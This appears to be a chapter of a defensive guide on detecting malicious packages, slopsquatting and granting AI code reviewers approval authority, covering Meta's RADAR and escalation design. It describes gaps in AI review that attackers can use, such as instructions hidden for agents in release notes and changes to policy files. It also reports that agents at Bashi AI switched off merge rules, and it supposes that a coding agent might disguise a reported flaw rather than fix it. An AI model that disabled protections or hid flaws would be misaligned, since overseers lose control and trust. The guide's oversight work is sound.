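Harmless and malicious packages use many of the same functions. A build tool and a password stealer may both run system commands, so a detector has to infer what the code is for. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* Four results show how much the method matters.

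| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares code with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| SocketAI | Language model that judges the code alone | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% |

IntelGuard and SocketAI ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, instructed the model to challenge its own findings of suspicious code and examined at most 20 files per package. A team should therefore ask a vendor which model the tool uses and also what evidence that model receives. GuardDog came close to the best result without a model. The test may favour it slightly, because the experts who labelled the packages used it to find suspicious code.

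Nearly half the packages in the test were malicious, a far higher share than in ordinary use. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless packages. At that rate, if one package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 6% of IntelGuard's warnings would be right. The share may be higher across a whole registry, because the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which cause more false alarms than average.

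In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) found that about one in 1,000 of 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, was malicious. They set their machine-learning detector to raise very few false alarms. Over 37 days it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, so just over half of its warnings were right, but nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed.

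Install scripts are a useful warning sign that can be checked without a model. Guo and colleagues found them in 82% of the malicious packages and cite an earlier study that found them in only 2.2% of npm packages in general. But the commands are in package.json, and many detectors analyse only the program code. Guo and colleagues estimate that such detectors cannot detect 21% of malware for this reason.

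### Invented packages

AI models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of those names and waits for someone to install the package. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were invented. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had therefore caught up with the commercial models, but the best models had barely improved.

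All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. So far, few attackers seem to have exploited this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had an owner six months later, and at least one of those had contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

These rates come from models that answered without looking anything up. An agent that checks the registry first should do better. Small models that run on a developer's own computer can do worse if the prompt is misleading. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports invented names in 0% to 10% of routine tasks but in 40% to 73% of prompts designed to provoke them.

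Checking that a package name exists doesn't show that the package is safe, because a slopsquatted package exists too. The check must also account for packages that are imported under a different name from the one used to install them. For example, Python developers write "import cv2" to use opencv-python, and a tool that installed "cv2" would fetch whatever somebody had registered under that name.

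### Files that Copilot does not review

Copilot's code review skips the files in which a project lists its dependencies. GitHub's documentation gives package.json and Gemfile.lock as examples, and says that log files and SVG images are skipped too. *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* has a longer list, which adds package-lock.json, yarn.lock, requirements.txt, go.sum and others. It also includes whole folders where projects keep copies of outside code, such as "vendor" and "node_modules". Administrators can exclude more files, which GitHub says Copilot won't review either.

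A routine dependency update often changes only these files. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to changes that bots open, so a team can now request a review of such an update even though Copilot will skip every changed file. If the team takes the lack of comments to mean the update is safe, it will accept changes that no reviewer has examined.

The gap is harder to notice when a change also contains ordinary code. Suppose a coding agent writes 200 lines to add a discount feature to the shop and adds one invented package to package.json. Copilot may make sensible comments on the 200 lines, giving the impression that it reviewed the whole change. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that human reviewers miss such edits too, because they concentrate on the feature they asked for.

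The team therefore needs to record each file as flagged, cleared or not reviewed. If 150 of the example team's 886 clearances were for changes that touched only skipped files, the tool actually cleared at most 736 changes, and the team should leave the other 150 out of any estimate of its misses. A team that lets Copilot approve changes should leave dependency files and folders of outside code off the list of paths Copilot may approve. It should also submit a harmless change to a lock file (the file that fixes the exact version of every dependency) and read Copilot's approval assessment of it.

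### Which checks need a model

Many of these checks have a definite answer that a short program can look up, so a team should use fixed rules for them. A rule gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. Persuasive text doesn't affect its result, but OWASP warns that an attacker can hide instructions for an AI agent in a dependency's release notes.

| Fixed rule | Model, with evidence |
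|---|---|
| Does the package exist, and is it on the approved list? | Does the code do what the package is supposed to do? |
| Is the release at least seven days old, or is it a listed security fix? | Do the changes in the code match the release notes? |
| Does the exact version have a known vulnerability? | Can an attacker reach that vulnerability in this product? |
| Does the update add an install script? | What does the script do? |
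| Did the reviewer skip any changed file? | |
| Has the expiry condition of a "not affected" verdict come true? | |

The rules should run first, so that the model reviews only packages that are real, old enough and still in doubt. If the model flags an update that passed every rule, that is a good reason to hold it. But the model should not be able to clear an update that failed a rule, because whoever wrote a malicious package also wrote much of what the model reads about it.

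## Deciding what the tool may approve alone

If the example team counted its tool's clearances as approvals, four vulnerable changes a month could merge without human review, but people would no longer have to read the 882 safe changes that the tool clears. The team can give the tool this authority in four stages rather than for all its code at once. It should decide beforehand which results will lead it to extend that authority and which events will lead it to withdraw it.

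### Four stages of authority

These conditions would suit the example team. A team with more changes can ask for more evidence.

| Stage | What the tool does | What permits the next stage | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Reviews every change, but reviewers don't see the results | Measured precision and recall, and an acceptable cost per extra vulnerability found | People already catch nearly everything the tool finds, so the team drops it |
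| Advisory review | Comments, while people approve | No misses among 300 re-reviewed clearances of low-risk files | Precision falls by half, or reviewers stop reading what the tool clears |
| Binding approval on listed files | Approves changes that touch only low-risk files | Six months with no confirmed miss, and a fair comparison with human review | One confirmed miss |
| Wider approval | Approves ordinary code below a set risk score | Nothing, because people keep the riskiest code | A serious incident, or more reverts than among human-approved changes of similar risk |

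When the tool gets a new model, it returns to the silent trial, whatever stage it had reached. It should be possible to suspend the tool's approvals without anyone's agreement, but a named person should decide whether to restore them.

During the silent trial, only the person running it sees the tool's findings. Reviewers work as before, so the team can learn how many vulnerabilities the tool would catch that people miss. The example team's 114 warnings take 28.5 hours a month to check and include 16 real vulnerabilities, which is less than two hours for each. If people would have caught 12 of the 16 anyway, the tool adds only four, at about seven hours each. Once a reviewer has approved a change, the person running the trial has to report any real vulnerability the tool found in it, so that known flaws don't reach customers.

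Anthropic's Code Review is at the advisory stage because its findings neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's documentation. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. The tool could be finding more real problems or raising more false alarms, so a team can't use such a figure to justify moving to the next stage.

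The tool's advice can also make human review worse, because a reviewer who sees that the tool found nothing may read less carefully. The human approval then adds little. The team can check for this by hiding the tool's results on a random tenth of changes until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Missed flaws are too rare to compare between the two groups, but the team can compare reading times. If reviewers spend much longer on changes when they can't see the tool's results, they are relying on the tool.

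The advisory stage is also the time to adjust how strict the tool is. In October 2026 a developer of PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, found Claude "overly aggressive" as a reviewer and wrote guidance on when it should request changes. For example, it should leave existing problems for a separate fix. The team should finish these adjustments before collecting the 300 clearances, because each adjustment changes the tool being measured.

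### Choosing the low-risk files

To decide which files the tool may approve changes to alone, a team should consider the worst damage a bad edit to each file could do. The size of a change is a poor guide. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* gives the example of a 12-line edit that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows. That edit can lock the table and stop the whole service. A 3,000-line change that regenerates routine code from an updated specification is almost harmless.

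The shop could list its help pages and translations, if it stores them as plain text that the website never runs. It should leave out the code for logins, payments and invoices, the dependency files, the build scripts and the tool's own instructions. It should also leave out tests, because editing one can remove the check that would have caught the next flaw. A change that touches both listed and unlisted files goes to a person. GitHub's path settings for Copilot can enforce a list like this.

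Suppose 300 of the example team's 1,000 monthly changes touch only listed files, and one in 3,000 of those is vulnerable. With no review, a vulnerable change to these files would merge about every ten months. With its usual error rates, the tool would approve about 270 of these changes a month and let a vulnerable one through about once every four years. If it could approve everything it clears, four vulnerable changes would get through every month, so most of the safety comes from limiting it to the listed files.

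The team can't confirm a rate as low as one in 3,000 by sampling. If it re-reviews 300 clearances and finds no misses, the true rate is probably below 1%, but that still allows almost three misses a month among 270 approvals. The team therefore has to decide whether to list a file based mainly on what the file can do.

Companies sometimes offer clean records of about this size as evidence. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports that the software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. If one change in 500 caused an incident on average, 500 changes would still cause none 37% of the time.

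### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta has reached the fourth stage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which can review and merge a code change (a "diff" at Meta) without a person. Meta built RADAR because monthly changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly due to AI agents, while reviewers were getting to a falling share of changes within a day.

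RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them.

| Source of the change | AI review of each change | Usual risk limit | Conditions on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes mechanical edits | No | None | People have vetted the program |
| A program that uses AI to make its edits | Yes | Safest 20% | People have vetted its configuration |
| An AI agent following stored instructions | Yes | Safest 20%, or 50% with a strong safety record | A clean 60-day record and a daily cap |
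| A person | Yes | Safest 5% | An eligible job and a place on an on-call rota |

A fixed program that renames a function makes the same kind of edit every time, so people can vet the program once and skip reviewing its individual changes. An AI's edits vary, so RADAR checks each one. Meta's agent merges about 3,000 changes a week by following stored instructions called runbooks, each of which covers one kind of task, such as deleting unused code.

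When the agent deletes a function that nothing calls, RADAR sends the change to a person if it touches open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code whose owners require extra reviews. Meta also permanently bars some runbooks, including some that have caused incidents and any whose name contains certain words, such as "test".

A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. With a limit of 20%, only changes with scores in the lowest fifth continue. Organisations within Meta can set their own limits, and one has effectively turned this check off for automated changes, relying on the AI review instead.

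In that review, a language model reads the code and classifies each edit. Safe categories include deleting unused code, formatting and adding tests, while risk signals include logic errors, slow code and security flaws. RADAR approves the change only if every edit is in a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds even one risk signal, the change goes to a person.

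A confidence score of 8 out of 10 does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time, so a team that copies the confidence cut-off should test it on planted flaws. If the example team's tool misses ten of 50 planted flaws and gives nine of those ten a confidence of 8 or more, the cut-off will stop only one of the ten.

RADAR also has fixed checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. For example, a person's change must be the latest version, have no rejections, have acceptable test results, and contain no phrases or file types on a blocklist.

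Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. The cap limits how many bad approvals can build up before somebody notices that the reviewer is failing. The example team's tool would approve about 13 listed changes per working day, so a cap of 20 would rarely delay ordinary work. If the team took five working days to notice that the tool had started missing a type of flaw, at most 100 approvals would be in doubt. The cap would also stop a malfunctioning agent from merging thousands of changes overnight.

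Approved automated changes then wait for a set time before they merge, and a person can still reject them during that time. The delay helps only if somebody reads the changes. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so probably nobody reads most of the changes it approves. A small team can make better use of a delay by assigning one person each day to look through the approved changes.

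A runbook can merge changes this way only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged enough changes to judge it by. An incident-free record is stronger evidence when the runbook merges more changes. Sixty days without an incident rules out incident rates above about 0.5% at 10 changes a day (600 changes), and above about one in 40,000 at 2,000 a day (120,000 changes).

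The record is much weaker evidence about vulnerabilities. If 5% of hidden flaws surface each month, as in the earlier example, people will know of only about 10% of the flaws merged on the first day by the end of the 60 days.

Changes written by people go through two steps. If a change passes the first, its author can merge it at once and a colleague reviews it later. The second step is stricter and can waive the later review too. Reviewing after the merge is risky for security-sensitive code, because the code may be released before the review. At the software company Intercom, merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*.

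### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Adams and colleagues also report that median time to close fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took about 4.3 times as long to close.

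RADAR selects the changes that are least likely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people, so the safety ratios do not show that AI review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would contain 40% of the harmful ones, so their incident rate would be about 7% of the flagged group's, even if the same people reviewed both groups equally well. Stricter limits and the exclusion of sensitive code could widen the gap.

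Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They add that experts examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Whether a reviewer would have caught the incidents is closer to the right question, but Meta's own staff made that judgement after the incidents had happened.

The paper also gives the revert and incident rates as shares of all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. It is unclear whether the reverts and incidents came only from the 331,720 merged changes. If they did, the ratios per merged change would be about a half for reverts and a thirtieth for incidents.

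Meta also raised a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this did not make merging less safe. But it reports the same two ratios only for the whole period, so the average could hide a moderate rise in reverts after the limit was raised.

### A fair comparison with human review

Meta could test whether RADAR reviews as well as people do by taking the changes RADAR is ready to approve and sending a random half to people instead. Both groups would be equally risky on average, so a difference in reverts or incidents too large to be chance would be due to the reviewers.

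If 1% of the human-approved changes ended in a revert, such a test would need about 7,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. Meta's RADAR handles that many in days, but the example team, with 300 eligible changes a month, would need more than four years.

Meta's switch from 25% to 50% made an easier test possible. Changes between those two limits went to people before the switch, and RADAR could approve them afterwards. Comparing their revert rates before and after would remove much of the difference in risk, though other things may also have changed.

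The team would learn little about vulnerabilities from either test, because reverts and incidents mostly reflect faults that people notice quickly. For security, the team can give the same planted flaws to the tool and to its human reviewers. Suppose the tool catches 40 of 50 and the reviewers catch 30. The tool looks better, but if the reviewers caught six of the ten flaws it missed, the two together would catch 46, and letting the tool approve alone would lose those six. If the team already uses the tool as an adviser, the comparison that matters is between the tool alone and the two together, because binding approval removes the reviewer without adding another check.

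### PyTorch's GreenLight

PyTorch now has a version of RADAR called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight is open source and that its AI reviewer can approve changes from PyTorch's maintainers. The plan PyTorch (2026) published in May would limit the tool to maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. The aim was to speed up easy-to-review changes without lowering the standard for merging.

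RADAR also relies partly on trust in the author, but Meta excludes open-source code from it, and PyTorch is open source. GreenLight reduces some of the risk of open-source code by keeping out strangers, who could otherwise resubmit a harmful change until the tool approved it.

The restriction is a weaker safeguard against a maintainer's own mistakes. A maintainer may know the files well enough to approve a colleague's work and still overlook a flaw in code they have just written. Trusting the author also fails if an attacker steals the maintainer's account. In both cases, the AI reviewer may be the only other check with GreenLight.

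PyTorch's developers still expect people to read AI-written code. Their May guidance makes authors responsible for every line and keeps unreviewed AI code out of the main repository. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes an earlier helper tool that has Claude repair failed tests on changes people have already approved. A person still gives the final command to merge. A team could adopt a tool like this at the advisory stage, because it saves work after human approval without replacing that approval.

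### Merge practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies

OpenAI has gone further on one internal beta product by making human review of changes optional. According to *Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of the product's roughly one million lines of code. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. OpenAI reports that Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises until none of them objects.

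A loop like this can let through a flaw that an AI reviewer caught earlier, because the reviewer's results vary from run to run and each extra round is another chance to miss it. The loop also fails if Codex makes a reported flaw harder to recognise instead of repairing it. A fixed test for each reported flaw would guard against this, because the test would still fail after a cosmetic rewrite.

The practice on this product is also not evidence about OpenAI's other software. According to OpenAI's own forum in December 2025, Codex reviews every internal pull request, but those reviews could be advisory.

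Claude Ship, which Anthropic released in beta on 23 November 2026, divides the work among three agents. According to *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026), one agent reviews a change, another fixes problems, and a third can approve the change if the team's written policy allows it. Anthropic designed the fixing agent not to approve or merge changes, which separates writing a fix from approving it. However, all three agents are Claude, so they may miss the same problems.

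On the team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that developers reverted fell by more than 40%. The average change was therefore less likely to be reverted, but total reverts could still have risen. With exactly twice as many merges and a 40% lower share, they would have risen by 20%. Claude's review is also only one layer of the team's process, and a comparison over time can't separate its effect from that of better code or easier changes.

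Other companies let AI tools approve very different shares of their changes. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, 2026) report that an agent at the web-hosting company Vercel reviews and merges 58% of the changes in one repository. Intercom's figure is just over 19% across its two main codebases. The difference may only reflect how much of each company's work is routine, so neither figure is a sensible target for another team.

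### Limits on the tool's account

The tool needs an account on the code platform to approve anything. That account should only be able to read code and record approvals, each for one exact revision. It should not be able to edit code, merge changes, switch off branch protection, add files to the tool's own list or raise the tool's daily cap.

The platform has to enforce these limits through permissions. Telling the tool not to change the rules is weak protection if its account can change them, and agents at Bashi AI did switch off merge rules. The tool must also treat everything in a change as untrusted text, because the change's author can include words meant to influence the tool's verdict.

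A policy file needs extra care when it is in the same repository as the code, as with Claude Ship. An attacker could submit one harmless-looking change that adds the login code to the approved list, then a second that weakens the login. To prevent this, the tool should use the policy from the shared code, never the version in the change under review, and a person should approve every edit to the policy. The same rules should cover the tool's instructions, the risk limits and the code that runs the tool.

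A team that also uses an AI agent to write patches should give it a separate account from the AI reviewer's. If they share one, the platform can't detect whether the author has approved its own work. The team should also not give the reviewer access to passwords or release keys, because it can read code without them.

Someone should test the limits before the tool gives its first binding approval and again after any change to its permissions. They should use the tool's account on a private copy with the same settings to try to edit the policy, merge a change, raise the cap and approve a file not on the list, and every attempt should fail.

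## Sending decisions to a person

Escalating a decision to a person helps only if that person makes a better decision than the tool would have. People often don't, especially when they get many requests or when a request includes little information. A team therefore has to design its escalations as carefully as it chooses the tool.

### What should trigger an escalation

Fixed rules should trigger most escalations, because a tool that analyses a change incorrectly may also fail to escalate it. Meta's RADAR relies partly on such rules, and these five would suit the online shop.

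| Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sensitive code | The change touches any file outside the tool's approved list |
| High severity | If the finding is true, an attacker could read customers' data, take money or run code |
| Disagreement | Two runs or two tools reach different verdicts on the same revision |
| Missing validation | An exploit, test or scan did not run, or its result was inconclusive |
| Irreversible effect | The change deletes data, publishes something or sends data outside the company |

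Many developers already want the first rule. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The rule also works when the tool flags no problem with a change.

The severity rule should depend on what an attacker could do rather than on the tool's own rating. That rating can be too high, as in Anthropic's scan of open-source projects. If it were too low, a serious flaw would not reach the person who could correct the rating.

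Disagreement between two runs is a good reason to send a change to a person, because at least one of the runs is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the change is safe. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that had all passed a benchmark's tests, though 55 of the patches were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches a second time and never changed its verdict. But even the best combination of model and effort setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The true figure may be lower, because 32 of the 55 may have failed only a test that required more than the original request did.

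A second tool is most useful if it misses different flaws from the first. *CyberDual* (2026) describes one type of attack in which two Claude models missed mostly the same planted flaws, and another in which those two models and one from OpenAI missed mostly different ones.

Part of the case for escalating when a validation step is missing comes from the same work. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% of one type of attack when it ran code during its review, compared with about 70% when it only read the code. Part of the gap may arise because a reviewer that already suspects a flaw is more likely to test for it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI systems that sort security alerts, where missed attacks were strongly associated with failures to retrieve evidence. A redesigned system that reviewed each conclusion separately and required stronger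 evidence to close an alert cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends stronger warnings or a second confirmation for effects that are hard to undo. The rule must apply to the combined effect of several changes. In tests described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the system had no limit on the total. A code author could similarly delete old customer records through five changes that each look too small to matter.

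### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

Many tools report how confident they are, but a team that escalates only the low-confidence cases may miss mistakes if that confidence is poorly calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, the tool is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites several studies of code generation in which models' confidence often failed to match how often their code worked.

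Calibration alone is also not enough. The example team's tool is right about 882 of its 886 clearances, so it could report 99.5% confidence for every one and be almost perfectly calibrated, but those scores wouldn't help a reviewer find the four that are wrong.

The team should instead test whether misses get lower scores than correct clearances. Suppose 86 of the 886 clearances have scores below 95%, and one of the four misses is among them. Reviewing those 86 at half an hour each would take 43 hours and find one flaw. A random 86 would contain 0.4 flaws on average, so the score is better than chance, but the other three flaws would still get through. The team can plant flaws to get enough misses for this test.

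### What the person receives

An approval request is of little use if it doesn't show what will happen. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports of trouble with AI agents. In 31 of them, users had approved prompts that told them too little. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts.

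For the invoice patch, the shop's message could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to merge one exact revision, identified by its hash, by 14:00 today |
| Reason for asking | The patch touches invoice code, and one test did not run |
| Claim | Customers can no longer download other customers' invoices |
| Evidence | The exploit works on the old code and fails on the new code; the login and checkout tests pass; links lead to the saved output |
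| Not checked | Bulk downloads, because the test server was down; the accountants' monthly downloads, because no test exists |
| If the patch is wrong | Accountants may lose access; undoing the patch takes minutes but reopens the hole |
| Choices | Merge, send back with a reason, switch off invoice downloads until the tests have run, or pass to the deputy |
| If nobody answers | The patch stays unmerged, and the deputy receives the request at 14:00 |

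The "not checked" row is the most important, because without it a reader will probably assume the tool checked everything. A program should use the test results to fill in that row and the evidence, so that the tool can't leave out a failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in a system where one model checks another's commands. The checking model doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. A person reviewing the tool's work could be persuaded in the same way.

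The message should also hide the tool's recommendation until the person has recorded a first verdict. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), deciding first makes people rely less on wrong advice. Explanations can make people rely on wrong advice more, unless checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The message should also hide who wrote the patch, because of the bias Iannone and colleagues found.

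Extra material takes time to read even when it is optional. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches for their comments, because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well. Collapsing the patches for reviewers removed the delay.

### Who answers, and by when

Each request should go to one named person, because people who receive a group message tend to assume that somebody else will answer. The named person must know the code, have the authority to refuse and not be the author of the change. A deputy takes over if they have not answered by the deadline.

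| Decision | First person asked | Deadline | If the deputy doesn't answer either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to sensitive code | Owner of the code | Next working day | The change stays unmerged |
| Dismissing a serious finding | Security reviewer | Two working days | The finding stays open |
| Patch for a serious flaw, no known attacks | Security engineer on call | Four hours | The patch stays unmerged and the head of engineering gets a call |
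| Patch for a flaw that attackers are using | Security engineer on call, by phone | 15 minutes | The system switches off the affected feature |

Silence never counts as approval in this table. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes the same principle for AI agents, whose actions would go ahead only if every relevant check approved them. Tallam also separates escalating, when the agent waits for a person, from deferring, when it waits for a condition such as a finished test. If the condition isn't met by a deadline, the system decides again and often escalates. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if no user is there to ask.

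Stopping is a safe default for an agent that wants to delete files, but it isn't always safe for a security patch, because the vulnerability remains. This is why, in the last row of the table, the system switches off the affected feature. The team has to agree in advance that the system may do this, and test that it works.

### Waiting or rushing

A person who receives a security patch often has to choose between testing it properly and releasing it now. Two expected costs are relevant:

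attack losses avoided by rushing = chance of an attack during the delay × loss from an attack

breakage added by rushing = added chance that the patch breaks something × loss from the breakage

Suppose an attack on the shop's invoices would cost $500,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each day. Two days of testing would cut the chance that the patch breaks something from 20% to 5%, and a breakage would cost $40,000. The first row of the table uses these assumptions, and each later row changes one of them.

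| Assumption | Attack losses avoided by rushing | Breakage added by rushing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10,000 | $6,000 | Rush |
| The daily chance of an attack is 0.2% | $2,000 | $6,000 | Wait |
| Attackers are using the flaw, so the daily chance is 20% | $180,000 | $6,000 | Rush |
| The patch is in a core system, where a breakage costs $1 million | $10,000 | $150,000 | Wait |
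| The rushed patch closes the hole only half the time | $5,000 | $6,000 | Wait |

The fourth row resembles the NSA's outage in November 2026. The fifth is a realistic worry with AI-written patches, as the FLAWED study showed.

Nobody knows the daily chance of an attack precisely, but the chance at which the two costs are equal is easier to work out. Under the first set of assumptions, it is about 0.6% a day. The person then only has to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower, and a published exploit or a report of attacks elsewhere is often enough to decide that.

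The shop may also have a cheaper third choice, which is to switch off invoice downloads for two days. If this costs $1,500 in extra support work, then in the first row it is better than either rushing or waiting. The shop can't do the same with its login system, because customers need it for everything else.

### Emergency approval

When rushing is the right choice, the team needs a faster path that still includes some checks. Without one, people under pressure will switch off branch protection, and it may stay off. The shop could use these rules:

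1. The engineer on call declares an emergency only if attackers are using the flaw or a working exploit is public, and switching off the feature would be worse than rushing. The AI tool can't declare one.
2. Two people approve one exact revision, and neither of them wrote it. The approval expires after four hours.
3. The exploit must fail on the patched code, the existing tests must pass, and the previous version must be ready to restore. The approvers list every check they skipped.
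4. By the end of the next working day, someone who took no part runs the skipped checks and reviews the patch. If it fails, that person can have it replaced or the feature switched off.
5. The team may use this path twice a month. A third use needs the head of engineering's approval.

The limit should not stop a real emergency fix, so the third request goes to a more senior person instead of being refused automatically. The limit is meant to alert someone who can add staff or slow the release schedule when emergencies are frequent. The team should also count late reviews, because a change merged under emergency approval has had fewer checks than a normal merge until its review is done.

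### The reviewers' workload

If each of the example team's 114 monthly flags takes 30 minutes to decide, the work takes 57 hours a month. Thirty minutes is twice the time assumed earlier for a quick check, because the person now has to examine the evidence and choose what to do. People must also approve the changes to sensitive code that the tool clears, and the 57 hours don't include that time.

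A team that sets aside 60 hours for this might expect to cope comfortably. But flags arrive unevenly, and some take much longer than others. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer at a time, the average wait before a review starts is

time per review × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the available hours in use. At 57 of 60 hours, utilisation is 95% and the average wait is 9.5 hours of reviewing time. Since the team reviews for about three hours a day, that is more than three working days. With 80 hours available, the wait falls to about 1.2 hours of reviewing time, or a third of a day. Teams therefore need spare capacity to meet their deadlines, and urgent requests have to jump the queue.

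Suppose the developers submit twice as many changes, perhaps with the help of AI, and the number of reviewers stays the same. The tool now raises 228 flags a month, which take 114 hours to review. The reviewers have only 60 hours, so they get through 120 flags and leave 108. If they take flags in no particular order, about 15 of the month's 32 real vulnerabilities will go unreviewed that month. After three months, 324 flags are waiting, and clearing them would take 2.7 months even if no new ones arrived.

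The reviewers may instead keep up by spending 16 minutes on each flag. This is harder for a manager to notice because no backlog appears. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI-written code. Half said that agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

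The team can add reviewers, make the tool more precise or stop escalating the flags that matter least. Simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* support escalating fewer flags only if the remaining ones are those that matter, though the results depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire. The team should rank flags by the damage an attacker could do and limit how many decisions each reviewer makes per day. When the queue reaches that limit, the team should hold back low-risk changes rather than let the tool approve them.

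### Whether people catch wrong recommendations

Recent experiments suggest that people miss most errors when nothing warns them to look. The largest is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

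Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because the code was not their own. They also judged single commands rather than reviewing patches. Still, the drop during a session is consistent with Anthropic's data on its users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem to pay more attention when requests are less frequent and give them more to consider.

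Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the visible checks, participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

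Visible failures seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The samples were small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Evidence from real projects is less direct. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The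 researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

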